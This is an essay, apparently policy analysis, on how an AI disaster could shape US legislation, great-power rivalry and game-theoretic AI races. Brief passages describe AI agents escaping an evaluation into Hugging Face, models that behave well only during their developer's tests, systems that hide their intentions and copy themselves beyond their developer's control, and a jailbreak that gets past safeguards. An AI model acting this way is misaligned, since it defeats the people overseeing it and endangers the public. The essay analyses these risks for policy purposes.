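After an AI disaster, lawmakers may choose misdirected regulation, meaning rules that prevent a repeat of the visible failure but do little about catastrophic AI risk. A halt to frontier development, by contrast, would at least apply to the most dangerous systems.

Regulation can miss the larger risk even if everyone acts sensibly. In the case of the AI system that let several thousand intensive-care patients die, the general problem is that an AI system pursued a goal nobody had intended. But investigators ask how hospital machines could do this, so they treat the problem as "AI in hospitals". Lawmakers want a remedy they can write quickly and explain to the families, so they require a doctor to approve every change to a ventilator's settings. The rule works, and Congress returns to other business. But the rule doesn't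 cover the far more capable system the developer is now training, because that system doesn't control ventilators.

Such a rule would save patients but might have no effect on existential risk. It would be worse if it displaced a better rule, for example if Congress felt it had dealt with AI and dropped a plan to test all frontier models. The response could also raise existential risk directly if Congress paid developers to build a more capable AI to supervise the one in the hospital.

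The disaster raises existential risk by displacing a better rule only if that rule already existed or would have passed anyway. If only the disaster made the better rule possible, losing it wastes an opportunity but leaves the risk about where it would have been without the disaster.

In the invented example with four responses, a narrow fix had a 40% chance and left the risk at 10%. If one in four narrow fixes instead raised the risk to 14%, the total risk would rise by 0.4 percentage points. That is twice the 0.2-point increase the disaster caused in the original example, so the result depends heavily on how often misdirected regulation does harm.

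### Locked doors, new laboratories and closed reactors

After the hijackings of 11 September 2001, many airlines fitted cockpit doors that only a pilot inside could open, according to The National. On 24 March 2015 Andreas Lubitz, the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight, waited until he was alone in the cockpit and locked the door, which kept everyone else from stopping him as he flew the plane into the French Alps. He killed all 150 people on board, according to Flying's *Germanwings Final Report Released*.

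French investigators announced in BEA's *Accident to the Airbus A320-211 registered D-AIPX* that they would study the cockpit door's locking system, but they recommended no change to it. Their 11 recommendations were mainly about pilots' mental health and when doctors should break confidentiality. Euronews (2016) reported that a private doctor had recommended psychiatric hospital treatment for Lubitz two weeks before the crash. European authorities also recommended keeping two people in the cockpit at all times, though Germany's pilots' union thought this would create more danger than it removed.

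The investigators may well have been right about the locks. The 2001 attacks killed nearly 3,000 people, about 20 times as many as Lubitz did, so a lock that prevents one such attack could be worth having even if it makes several crashes like his possible. The locks therefore show that a defence against outsiders can protect a dangerous insider, but not that a narrow fix does more harm than good. Similarly, if a government sealed off AI laboratories to keep out foreign spies, outside experts might find it harder to discover that a developer was losing control of its own system.

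The response to the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, is more worrying because it gave more people access to dangerous pathogens. In 2008 the FBI alleged that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory had sent the letters on his own. He killed himself before the case went to court, and people still question who was to blame, according to Medical Xpress (2013). By then the government was spending $1 billion a year on new biodefence research.

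GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, measured the expansion. Between 2004 and 2008, the main federal programme went from 415 to 1,362 registered laboratories at the second-highest safety level, which suits the riskier work with anthrax. Its inspectors increased from 25 to 28, while its budget fell. GAO found that no federal agency was responsible for assessing the total risk from the new laboratories.

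If the FBI was right about the culprit, the risk of another insider attack depends more on how many people have access to the pathogens than on how many laboratories hold them. The number of people with approved access rose 24%, from 8,335 to 10,365, so the risk probably grew much less than the tripling of laboratories suggests. Congress had also required FBI background checks for these workers, and some institutions had begun to monitor their reliability, though nobody had evaluated whether the monitoring worked. The research might also lead to vaccines or treatments that save many more people than the five killed in the attack.

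The letters only partly explain the expansion, which began in the 1990s and accelerated after the attack, according to GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2013). More than 11 years after the letters, GAO was still reporting that nobody had assessed how many such laboratories the country needed. The government had spent heavily to defend against another attack without checking whether the spending made one more likely.

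In response to the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, Germany immediately closed almost half of its nuclear plants and decided to close the rest by 2022. Coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost power. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019) estimates the cost at about $12 billion a year. More than 70% of that came from an estimated 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020). At that rate, replacement coal power would kill as many people as Lubitz did about every seven weeks, but nobody could identify which deaths it had caused.

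The published version of the study, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), lowered the estimated cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, so the figure of 1,100 deaths may be too high. It still concluded that officials would have to greatly overestimate the danger of a nuclear accident to think the closures worthwhile.

Germany went beyond a narrow fix and decided to close all its reactors. If the study is right, its mistake was to overlook what would replace them. A country that closed its AI laboratories after a disaster could make the same mistake, because its businesses would still want the services those laboratories had sold and might buy them from less careful developers abroad. This is a reason for countries to restrict AI development together, or to restrict AI imports as well as domestic development.

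### What each kind of disaster would teach

People are especially likely to learn the wrong lesson from an AI disaster because the system involved will probably be much weaker than the ones that could cause an existential catastrophe. People might correct only the faults of that weaker system. *If Anyone Builds It*, the online supplement to a book that argues against building superintelligence, predicts that a rogue superintelligence would leave nobody in a position to respond. If so, a disaster that people can learn from would almost have to come from a less capable system.

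The supplement gives two examples. In one, a terrorist uses AI to make a biological weapon, and AI companies respond by asking for permission to rush ahead with better AI for pandemic defence. In the other, the terrorist first has to "jailbreak" the model, or trick it into ignoring its safeguards. The companies then say that the trick worked only because the model was too stupid to notice it, and that the solution is a more intelligent model that better understands its own situation.

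Both replies are partly true, which makes them more likely to mislead. AI might well speed up the development of a vaccine. But a specialized program for designing vaccines doesn't need a frontier model's general abilities, so a government could pay for the program without letting companies rush ahead with everything else. A more intelligent model might also be harder to trick. But a model that can detect a user's deception may also be able to detect its developer's tests, and could behave well only during them. Making models more capable might therefore reduce misuse while making a loss of control harder to detect.

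A misuse disaster would mainly teach governments to control who uses AI and for what. They might make companies check customers' identities, train models to refuse dangerous questions in biology, and screen orders for synthetic DNA. These measures would be valuable, especially because a later engineered pandemic could be far worse than the first. But they are all designed for AI systems that do what their users want. A developer could comply with all of them and still train a system it couldn't control.

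A few measures would help with both dangers. For example, better protection of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would make it harder for criminals to steal a model and for a model to copy itself elsewhere.

People would learn a more useful lesson from a loss-of-control disaster, that AI can kill people without anyone wanting it to. But engineers still might not know how to fix the cause. The supplement contrasts AI with the Apollo programme. After a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, NASA concluded that a damaged wire near a leaking coolant line had probably started it, and that pure oxygen and flammable materials in the cabin had made it worse. NASA then built a spacecraft that worked on 15 of the next 16 missions. AI developers can't trace bad behaviour to a part in this way, so they usually retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare.

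The supplement goes a little too far in saying that nobody can analyse such failures in detail, since investigators of the July 2026 break-in had tens of thousands of the agents' messages to study. But a record of what the agents did doesn't show which part of their training made them willing to do it. A law that required the developer to "correct the fault" after a disaster might lead only to more retraining, which could leave the next system with the same tendency and more skill at hiding it.

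People sometimes respond to a disaster with measures that go far beyond its cause. The supplement's example is the invasion of Iraq, which some US officials had wanted before the September 11 attacks. Politicians who already want to ban superintelligence might similarly use a small disaster caused by a weak AI system to pass a ban. After a disaster, whatever its cause, politicians are likely to turn to bills already before Congress, so the contents of those bills matter a great deal.

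### Which of the 2026 bills would restrain a dangerous developer?

The most dangerous AI system might be one that no customer has used, such as a company's newest model, which it keeps to itself and uses to design the next one. A law aimed at existential risk would have to cover that model and let officials intervene before it did any harm. The best-known US proposals differ widely on both points.

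| Proposal | Would it cover a model used only inside the company? | When could officials stop the model? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Apparently not | After an incident outside testing |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Guidelines at most | It gives them no power to do so |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill | Not until the company wanted to release it | Before release |
| Frontier Act | Yes | Before any harm, if the danger is imminent |
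| Sanders and Casar's ban | Yes | As soon as the ban took effect |

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to companies that offer an expensive AI system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. It therefore seems not to cover a company's unreleased model, even if the company's older models earned billions. The bill as written also doesn't cover open-weight models, according to the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, one of its two sponsors. Lieu called them a difficult problem, because a company can't repair a model that people have already downloaded.

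The homeland security secretary could order a shutdown only after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include a loss of control, an AI system hiding its actions from the people monitoring it, and unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of economic damage. But none of these counts if it happens during "structured testing".

That exception might have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during an evaluation for which OpenAI had deliberately left some safeguards off, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). OpenAI could argue that the whole episode was part of a test, and the government could reply that the test ended when the agents got out. The draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI said it was responsible, so its drafters probably hadn't considered such a case.

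A shutdown requirement would still help in an accident like the one in the hospitals, where switching the system off after the first deaths could prevent any more. Carson called the bill an important step, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). But someone has to know that a system is dangerous before switching it off. An AI system capable enough to hide its intentions might give nobody a reason to switch it off until it had copied itself to computers outside the company's control.

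The Stop Rogue AI Act would do even less to restrain a developer, since it offers only guidelines for tracking AI agents. The guidelines might help mainly after a disaster, when investigators could find out more quickly whose agent had caused it. If they traced a blackout to an American company's agent, the government would have less reason to blame a foreign state.

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would require the most powerful developers to submit models to the government before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Testing before release could catch a chatbot that helps terrorists, but not a model that escaped during training. A company that never planned to sell its best model might not have to submit it.

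The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes much closer to addressing the larger danger. The commerce secretary's emergency power would extend to a model's development and internal use, and the catastrophic risks it covers include harm by a model that evades its developer's control. The secretary could act before anyone had died. A provisional order could last 45 days, and a final order 90 days, with renewals for as long as the secretary kept finding the danger imminent. Anyone who deliberately broke an order could face 10 years in prison.

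The secretary might find it hard to show that a model still in training posed an imminent danger. Under the bill, no other official, not even the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through these orders. This would make it harder for a president to use an AI emergency as an excuse to seize control of the industry, but it would also leave no alternative if the secretary refused to act.

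The bill's other main safeguard is regular assessment by licensed outside organizations, which would cover internal use as well as products. The assessors couldn't halt a project, but they would have to refer an imminent danger to the secretary within 72 hours. However, they would judge a company's precautions by whether the expected benefits of its models outweigh the catastrophic risk. A company that hoped to cure cancer could argue that its model passed this test even if it had a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all eight billion people alive. That risk amounts to eight million expected deaths, and cancer kills about ten million people a year.

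The assessments would also not cover some dangerous developers. They apply only to companies that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI. A laboratory that spent $30 billion of its investors' money but sold almost nothing would be exempt, although the secretary could still issue an emergency order against it. The whole bill applies only to models above the same computing threshold as California's SB 53. Officials could raise these thresholds but not lower them, so if better methods let developers train a dangerous model below the computing threshold, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

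The Frontier Act could also displace better rules, because it would override state laws that require developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo audits or report incidents. Several states already had such laws, so a weak federal version would remove protection that existed before the disaster. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a related US House draft from early June, would also have replaced some state laws. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads a safety group, said a national standard should protect people at least as much as the rules it overrides, according to ArcaMax. Trahan's revised version would largely avoid this problem because it would override only weaker state laws.

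Sanders and Casar's bill is the only one of the five that would stop a company from working towards superintelligence even if officials saw no imminent danger. It covers the right activity but would be much harder to pass and enforce than the other four.

The June draft, which came a month before the break-in, also provided for independent audits. Legislators who want broad rules can therefore write them before a disaster. They may have to, because bills written in the weeks after one are likely to focus on whatever has just gone wrong.

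### How a narrow law can grow

Supporters of a narrow law can reply that it creates an agency and legal powers that Congress can later extend, as happened with dangerous pathogens. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Congress passed a broad antiterrorism law that included a power to regulate transfers of certain pathogens between laboratories, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention set up a programme to do this. After the attacks of 2001, Congress extended the programme to anyone who possessed or used those pathogens, and required laboratories to register. By April 2009, according to GAO, the programme had referred 48 organizations for possible penalties, and 13 of them had faced fines totalling about $2 million.

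Congress therefore had a working programme to build on when it wanted stricter rules. The drug law of 1962 also built on an existing agency, the FDA. An AI agency that began by collecting incident reports could acquire technical staff and years of evidence that would help it take on a larger job after a disaster. The AI Kill Switch Act might be useful for this despite its gaps. It requires the homeland security secretary to revise each year which companies and systems it covers, so a determined secretary might extend it to unreleased models without waiting for Congress.

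The pathogen example is less encouraging in two other ways. Congress extended the rules only after another deadly attack, and with AI the next disaster might be the existential one. The extended programme still covered only listed pathogens, so in 2009 no US law provided for federal oversight of every high-containment laboratory. An AI agency that began with hospital software might likewise spend its growing budget on software for schools and banks and never inspect a training run.

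Lawmakers can reduce this danger when they write the first law. Even if they can agree only on a narrow rule for hospitals, they can give the agency the right to inspect any frontier developer, let it lower thresholds as well as raise them, and leave stronger state laws in force. Companies would probably object to the first two provisions, but objecting would be harder soon after the disaster.

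## Whether fear of catastrophe slows a race: two game models

A national law restrains only the developers that the government can reach. If a rival country is close behind, a government may fear losing to it more than it fears an accident at home. A disaster would presumably make both sides more afraid of AI, and the hopeful forecast depends on that fear slowing them down. Economists have tested this idea with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

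Two game models seem to lead to opposite conclusions. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, David Tan (2025, revised May 2026) concludes that a race continues no matter how bad the shared catastrophe would be. In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) find that enough danger can make cooperation stable. The central algebra is simple and correct in both, so the disagreement must come from the assumptions.

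### Why the catastrophe cancels out

In Tan's model, two players compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI). The first to deploy is the leader, and the other is the follower. If the system does what its developer intends, the players divide a prize. Tan expects the follower's share to be close to zero, because AGI would let the leader dominate its rival economically and militarily. If the system fails, both players suffer the same catastrophe. Only the leader pays the entry cost, the money needed to deploy.

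Leader's payoff = (chance of success × leader's part of the prize) − (chance of failure × cost of the catastrophe) − entry cost

Follower's payoff = (chance of success × follower's part of the prize) − (chance of failure × cost of the catastrophe)

A player deciding whether to lead or follow compares these two payoffs. The catastrophe reduces both by the same amount, so it doesn't change the difference between them. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect".

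As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose the prize is worth 100, the follower gets none of it, the chance of failure is 20% and the entry cost is 5.

| Cost of the catastrophe to each side | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff | Advantage of leading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55 | −20 | 75 |
| 300 | 15 | −60 | 75 |
| 500 | −25 | −100 | 75 |
| 1,000 | −125 | −200 | 75 |

Once the loss from the catastrophe exceeds 375, even the leader expects a net loss from deploying. It deploys anyway, because letting its rival deploy would be worse by 75. Tan calls this the "suicide region".

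The suicide region lies between two values of the prize. Leading beats following above the lower value, and deploying is worthwhile in itself above the upper one. If the catastrophe causes a loss of 500, these values are 6.25 and about 131, so a prize of 100 falls between them. If the loss is 1,000, the upper value rises to about 256 while the lower one stays at 6.25. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the region, and the players would go ahead in more cases where both expect to lose. They are no more eager to do so, since the advantage of leading with a prize of 100 is still 75.

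### What a warning shot would do in Tan's model

Tan applies this result to warning shots. His examples include a market crash set off by a trading agent, an AI system that cuts power to hospitals to balance the grid, and terrorists who use open models to make a new pathogen. Suppose such an event convinced both players that each would lose 1,000 instead of 500 in a full catastrophe. Each player's expected loss would rise by 100 whether it led or followed, so neither would have a new reason to wait.

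A warning shot could even speed up the race if each side trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Suppose each player thinks its own system has a 20% chance of failing and its rival's has a 30% chance. The advantage of leading would then be 75 plus a tenth of the cost of the catastrophe. If a disaster doubled their estimate of that cost from 500 to 1,000, the advantage would rise from 125 to 175. Tan calls the extra amount the "saviour premium" and points out that Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman have all defended their part in the race on similar grounds, although they can't all be right about being safer than the others.

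If a company's own system had caused the disaster, the company might reverse its estimates in the same equation, giving its own system a 30% chance of failing and its rival's only 20%. Its advantage from leading would then be 65 minus a tenth of the cost, so it would prefer the rival to go first if the cost exceeded 650. Its rivals might become more confident that they should lead. Even in Tan's model, then, a disaster could slow one developer while encouraging the others, though few companies would publicly admit that a competitor was safer.

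### If both sides can still hold back

So far, each player has had to choose between leading and following. Now suppose the two sides can enforce an agreement not to deploy, which is worth 10 to each. A player who breaks it gets the leader's payoff, which is 75 minus a fifth of the cost of the catastrophe. Because holding back avoids the catastrophe, its cost no longer cancels out, and deploying becomes the worse choice once that cost exceeds 325.

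Tan's comparison with nuclear weapons depends on this difference. In his formula for a nuclear standoff, a more destructive war makes a country less willing to strike first. He attributes this to the threat of retaliation, which an AI race lacks. But he also sets the payoff for waiting at zero in the nuclear formula, because waiting preserves the peace, whereas in his AI formula the rival deploys while the player waits. If waiting were also worth zero in the AI example, a catastrophe with a loss greater than 375 would deter both sides without any retaliation.

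In Abraham and colleagues' model, both sides can hold back from the start. Two countries each choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one with less care over risk. The first to reach AGI receives A and the second receives a smaller amount, B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If either or both accelerate, both lose c because of the added danger.

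When both are cautious, a country that breaks ranks and accelerates can expect to gain:

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) − c

Suppose A is 100, B is 0 and the cautious country would still have a 30% chance of being first. A country that accelerates alone then gains 20 minus the shared cost. If that cost is below 20, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither accelerated. If it is above 20, mutual caution is stable because neither country gains by abandoning it. The shared cost has to exceed only the value of the extra chance of winning, not the full value of winning, so a country could want AGI very much and still prefer an agreement that its rival kept.

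Mutual acceleration also remains stable, however large the shared harm. A country that expects its rival to accelerate will face that harm whatever it does, so the harm doesn't affect its choice, just as in Tan's model. Abraham and colleagues therefore think the countries can cooperate only if each can check what the other is doing.

The two models therefore give the same result for a country that is certain its rival will race. They differ on whether both sides can still choose restraint. Tan says that the RAND model describes the choice before a race begins, whereas his own starts with the race under way and has the rival accelerating by default.

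In most real cases, a player is probably unsure whether its rival will race. In the simplified example, suppose that a player who deploys always does so first. A player who holds back receives 10 if its rival also holds back, and otherwise becomes the follower. The table shows how likely the rival must be to hold back before it makes sense for the player to do the same.

| Cost of the catastrophe | Trust needed |
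|---|---|
| 325 | 100% |
| 500 | 68% |
| 1,000 | 36% |
| 2,000 | 18% |

With no trust, the estimated harm from a catastrophe makes no difference, as Tan found. With some trust, fear makes restraint easier. A disaster that doubled the estimated harm from 500 to 1,000 would nearly halve the trust needed. But the disaster could also reduce trust. If each side's estimate of the chance that the other would hold back fell from 70% to 30%, an agreement that had worked before the disaster would fail after it, even though both sides were more afraid.

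### Whether a race can stop once it has started

Even if Tan is right that a race is already under way, the players may still be able to stop. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than the companies can develop AI at full speed. A disaster becomes possible when the more capable system gets ahead of safety research, and it would permanently end both companies' profits.

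The result depends on how dangerous it is to get ahead. When the danger is low, both companies race. When it is moderate, they may race or keep pace with safety research, and either pattern can be stable. When it is high, permanent racing by both is not stable, because the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

Here the shared disaster still affects the leader's choice, because the leader's speed changes the risk. It can avoid danger by slowing down, at least until its rival catches up, whereas Tan's follower cannot prevent the leader's failure. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples with moderate danger, a leader that slows down against a rival determined to race earns about 1.5% less than if it had kept racing. That loss is enough to keep both companies racing, although both would do better if they slowed down together.

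A warning shot could therefore move companies from a situation where only racing makes sense to one where restraint is possible but not guaranteed. They would still have to expect restraint from each other, and secrecy makes that harder. A company that can hide a more capable system for long enough can gain a lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh think placing outside evaluators within companies could help by shortening this delay. Amodei and Altman promised such access in September 2026, but a disaster would work against this if it led companies to hide their best systems.

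Abraham and colleagues also consider a longer race in which AGI might arrive in any round and both countries profit from ordinary AI in the meantime. In their example, a shared cost of 10 is too low to make caution stable in a single round. In the longer race, caution still works at that cost if it earns about 1.1 more per round than accelerating alone, assuming AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round. If the chance is 50%, caution has to earn 10 more. A disaster could help if it made customers less willing to buy from hasty developers, but this matters much less when AGI seems close.

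In another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, the basic game ends in mutual sabotage. Destabilizing weapons and the possibility of a preemptive attack make matters worse, but adding existential and systemic risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

### How much the other assumptions matter

**Winner takes all.** In the simplified example, giving the follower a quarter of the prize cuts the advantage of leading from 75 to 35, and giving it about 47% removes the advantage. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) acknowledges that companies don't always gain an advantage by moving first and that latecomers may do better. Abraham and colleagues add that hasty development might cause minor accidents, and that the public backlash could reduce the benefit of being first. A mid-sized disaster could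 provoke a larger backlash and reduce that benefit further, but a government that expected AGI to decide the balance of military power might not care much about lost customers.

A race may not be justified even if winning it would bring a decisive advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions behind a US race for superintelligence also imply that the race would be extremely dangerous, partly because it would raise the risk of war between great powers. They describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which both sides would prefer to cooperate if each could rely on the other to do the same.

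The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates when a state would choose to pause. It assumes that a state that wins the race has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. For two evenly matched states with little uncertainty about the technology, its formulas imply that each would join a mutual pause if a catastrophe were at least about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory was good. If the loser kept 30% of the value of winning, that threshold would fall to about 0.8.

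Each state would even pause alone, against a racing rival, if the figure reached about 8.9, because a state that pauses in this model can still win, and if it does, there is no catastrophe. That assumption may be too optimistic for a complete halt, since a state that had stopped development couldn't reach superintelligence first. It makes more sense if pausing means slowing down to take precautions.

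The cancellation effect requires a catastrophe to hurt both sides equally, as extinction would but most accidents would not. If a failed system reduced the leader's payoff by 500 and the follower's by only 100, leading would be worse than following by 5 in the simplified example. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a race game in which a company's unsafe choices add to its own private risk, which it can't spread across its rivals. A government might therefore be careful to avoid a deadly failure in its own hospitals, yet keep racing towards a system that could kill everyone. If so, a disaster might make current products safer without slowing the race to AGI.

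**Two players.** Tan argues that adding players doesn't affect his result, because the shared catastrophe still cancels out between any two of them. But more players could make restraint much harder. If a catastrophe means a loss of 500, a player needs a 68% chance that every rival will hold back. One rival that is 90% likely to hold back is well above that threshold. With four such rivals deciding independently, the chance that all of them hold back falls to about 66%, which is slightly too low. Roussel and colleagues also expect extra players to make a moratorium less attractive.

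**The chance of failure.** Tan mainly considers a warning shot that makes people think a catastrophe would be worse. A disaster could also convince them that one is more likely. If the estimated chance of failure rose from 20% to 50%, the advantage of leading over following would fall from 75 to 45. It would reach zero only at 95%, so a player who was sure its rival would deploy would still race at nearly any estimate. But if both sides could enforce restraint, the same rise would reduce the loss from catastrophe needed to make deploying the worse choice from 325 to 70. Evidence that AI systems often escape control could therefore strengthen an existing agreement more than evidence that the results would be terrible.

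We can't tell from recent history which model is closer to the truth. Tan notes that the race between the US and China accelerated in 2024 and 2025, just as experts were warning about existential risk. Roussel and colleagues see the warnings since 2023 as a reason for hope, because governments responded with safety summits and new safety institutes. But people came to expect much more from AI over the same period, so the race might have accelerated even if fear kept it slower than it would otherwise have been.

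### Whether a disaster could bring about Tan's remedies

Tan thinks a warning shot could still help if it led governments to change what the players stand to gain or lose, and he proposes two ways of doing this.

With private liability, a developer would deposit a large sum before deploying AGI and lose the money if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. Only the leader would pay, so this cost wouldn't cancel out. However, Tan's equation counts the deposit as lost only if the system fails, so in the simplified example the deposit would have to exceed 375 to make leading worse than following. Tan's description of the policy implies that a developer deploying without a certificate would be certain to lose the deposit, in which case anything above 75 would be enough. The certificate would then have to be hard to get without real evidence of safety.

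Tan recommends a deposit equal to twice what each player would lose in the catastrophe, because someone deciding for both players would count both players' losses. He admits that nobody could deposit twice the loss from global ruin. Smaller deposits would still discourage some unsafe deployments, and he thinks they would work best against severe but survivable failures.

A mid-sized disaster would make such a law easier to pass, because legislators would have to answer to bereaved families and could calculate the deposit from actual losses. But the best-known congressional bills of 2026 rely mostly on audits, guidelines and government orders, so someone would probably need to draft the deposit proposal before the disaster. A law in one country would also restrain only that country's developers. Their foreign rivals would keep the full advantage of 75, and no court could make a government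 forfeit a deposit for its own secret project.

Tan's second remedy is prize-sharing, through a treaty or a "windfall clause" that gives the follower part of the wealth from AGI. If a catastrophe means a loss of 500 in the model, his formula requires a follower's share of about 49%, because even a slightly larger share of a large prize can make racing worthwhile. The promise would also be hard to believe, because if AGI gave the leader complete dominance, nobody could force the leader to pay afterwards. Sharing would be more credible if the follower received something before deployment, such as part-ownership of the project.

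Inspections could help with both remedies, but they also carry a risk. A player can be careful if it knows its rival is years from deploying AGI, but if inspectors report that the rival is about to deploy, the player may rush out an unsafe system before it loses. Tan therefore wants verification to come with prize-sharing, so that falling behind is less frightening.

A disaster could make rivals more willing to accept inspections and share the prize if both saw it as a failure of the technology. But if each blamed the other, sharing the prize would look like rewarding the culprit.

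## Blame and rivalry between great powers after a disaster

Rival governments are most likely to blame each other in the first days after a disaster, before anyone knows what caused it. Suppose electricity fails across several American states and engineers find AI agents in the grid's control systems. The agents might belong to a criminal, a foreign military or an American company that has lost track of them. Finding out whose they are could take weeks, but the president would have to decide that evening whether the country is under attack.

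Officials will be tempted to assume the worst, because missing a real attack could do more harm than preparing for an imaginary one. They put forces on alert, and the rival government sees the alert without knowing the reason for it. Officials also classify the evidence to protect their intelligence methods, so independent engineers can't correct a mistake. The president invokes emergency powers. Generals ask for faster AI to detect and answer attacks, even though AI caused this disaster. Each step makes some sense, but together they could lead the two countries into an arms race over an accident.

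An AI system's mistake can also start suspicion between great powers. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), which credits a CNN report, describes a near miss during the conflict between the United States and Iran in spring 2026. Analysts at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to process information about a Chinese cargo ship, and it produced a report that the ship was taking nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment and the Chinese foreign ministry said it knew nothing about it, so the details remain uncertain. If the boarding had gone ahead and sailors had died, Beijing would have found it hard to believe that a chatbot's error was to blame.

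In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde call the political part of this process "securitization". A leader presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something people value, usually the nation, and asks for measures that ordinary politics wouldn't allow. The attempt succeeds only if the audience accepts it. A disaster therefore leads to the securitization of AI only if someone describes AI as a threat to survival and others agree.

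If people came to see uncontrolled AI as the threat, rather than a foreign country, the exceptional powers might go to inspectors. But politicians already have China in mind as a rival. In September 2026, amid the alarm over a break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents from the American company OpenAI, the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, demanded a classified briefing. According to The Straits Times, he wanted it to cover the testing of frontier AI, AI-enabled attacks on American infrastructure, and Chinese access to advanced chips.

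### Three crises that went different ways

On 15 February 1898 the American battleship *Maine* exploded in Havana harbour, killing about 260 men. Cuba was a Spanish colony in revolt, and many American newspapers and politicians already wanted to intervene. Spain proposed a joint investigation, but the United States refused, so each country held its own. American investigators blamed a mine, without saying who had laid it, while Spanish investigators blamed an explosion inside the ship. Spain then offered to accept the verdict of impartial experts. President McKinley told Congress he had not replied, and the two countries went to war in April. In 1976 a study led by Admiral Hyman Rickover concluded that the explosion had probably started inside the ship, perhaps because of a fire in a coal bunker, though some later investigators have disagreed.

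In the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, the two sides had far less to dispute about the facts, because American aircraft had photographed the Soviet missiles. Important messages between John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev took hours to send and translate, so in June 1963 their governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link, the "hotline". In August they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty with Britain, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Negotiators had been working on a test ban since 1958 but couldn't agree on inspections for underground tests, so the treaty left those tests out.

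The 1963 agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union reduced fallout and made a war by misunderstanding less likely, but they did little to limit the weapons. Both countries kept testing underground, and the Soviet arsenal grew for another two decades, partly because Soviet leaders didn't want to have to back down again as they had in the Cuban missile crisis.

After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation. In August, Soviet scientists gave foreign experts an unexpectedly detailed account of the accident, although they put too much of the blame on the operators rather than the reactor's design. On 26 September, the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted two conventions. One requires countries to quickly notify others of an accident that could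 spread dangerous radiation across borders, and the other sets out how countries can ask for help. The agency had published guidelines on both subjects in the previous two years, which gave the negotiators a starting point.

In the Cuban missile crisis, the rival's part in the danger was clear, and nobody seriously thought Chernobyl was an attack. But the cause of the *Maine* explosion was unknown, and the American government turned down two offers that might have settled the question. Many Americans also expected to beat Spain easily, whereas Kennedy and Khrushchev both knew that a nuclear war could destroy their countries. The agreements that followed the missile crisis and Chernobyl required little of the governments that signed them, none of which had to give up a missile or close a reactor.

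Three famous cases are weak evidence, partly because people remember them for what came afterwards. The United States might have fought Spain even if the *Maine* had not sunk, and the test ban might have come without the Cuban missile crisis. Like Chernobyl, COVID-19 began with official secrecy in one country and harmed its neighbours, but it left the United States and China more suspicious of each other.

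### An accident at home, an accident abroad, or an attack

The closest parallel to Chernobyl is an accident with a country's own AI. If an American company's system kills Americans, the government has no foreign culprit to punish and can focus on the company. It might still keep the details secret to hide the system's weaknesses from China. It might also reject strict rules because they would help China catch up, as Speaker Johnson argued in 2026. Secrecy would be especially harmful if the system had spread abroad, because other countries would have less time to protect themselves.

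An AI accident in a rival country could lead a government either to seek cooperation or to race harder. Suppose a system built in China escapes and shuts down hospitals in California. The US government could conclude that nobody can control such systems yet and propose inspections in both countries. Or it could conclude that the Chinese are careless and that America must reach superintelligence first. The second conclusion is more flattering to the US, and in one game-theoretic model of an AI race it makes each side more eager to lead. The US government would also have to be convinced that the escape was an accident, and China's denial of an attack would be weak evidence because a government that had attacked deliberately would deny it too.

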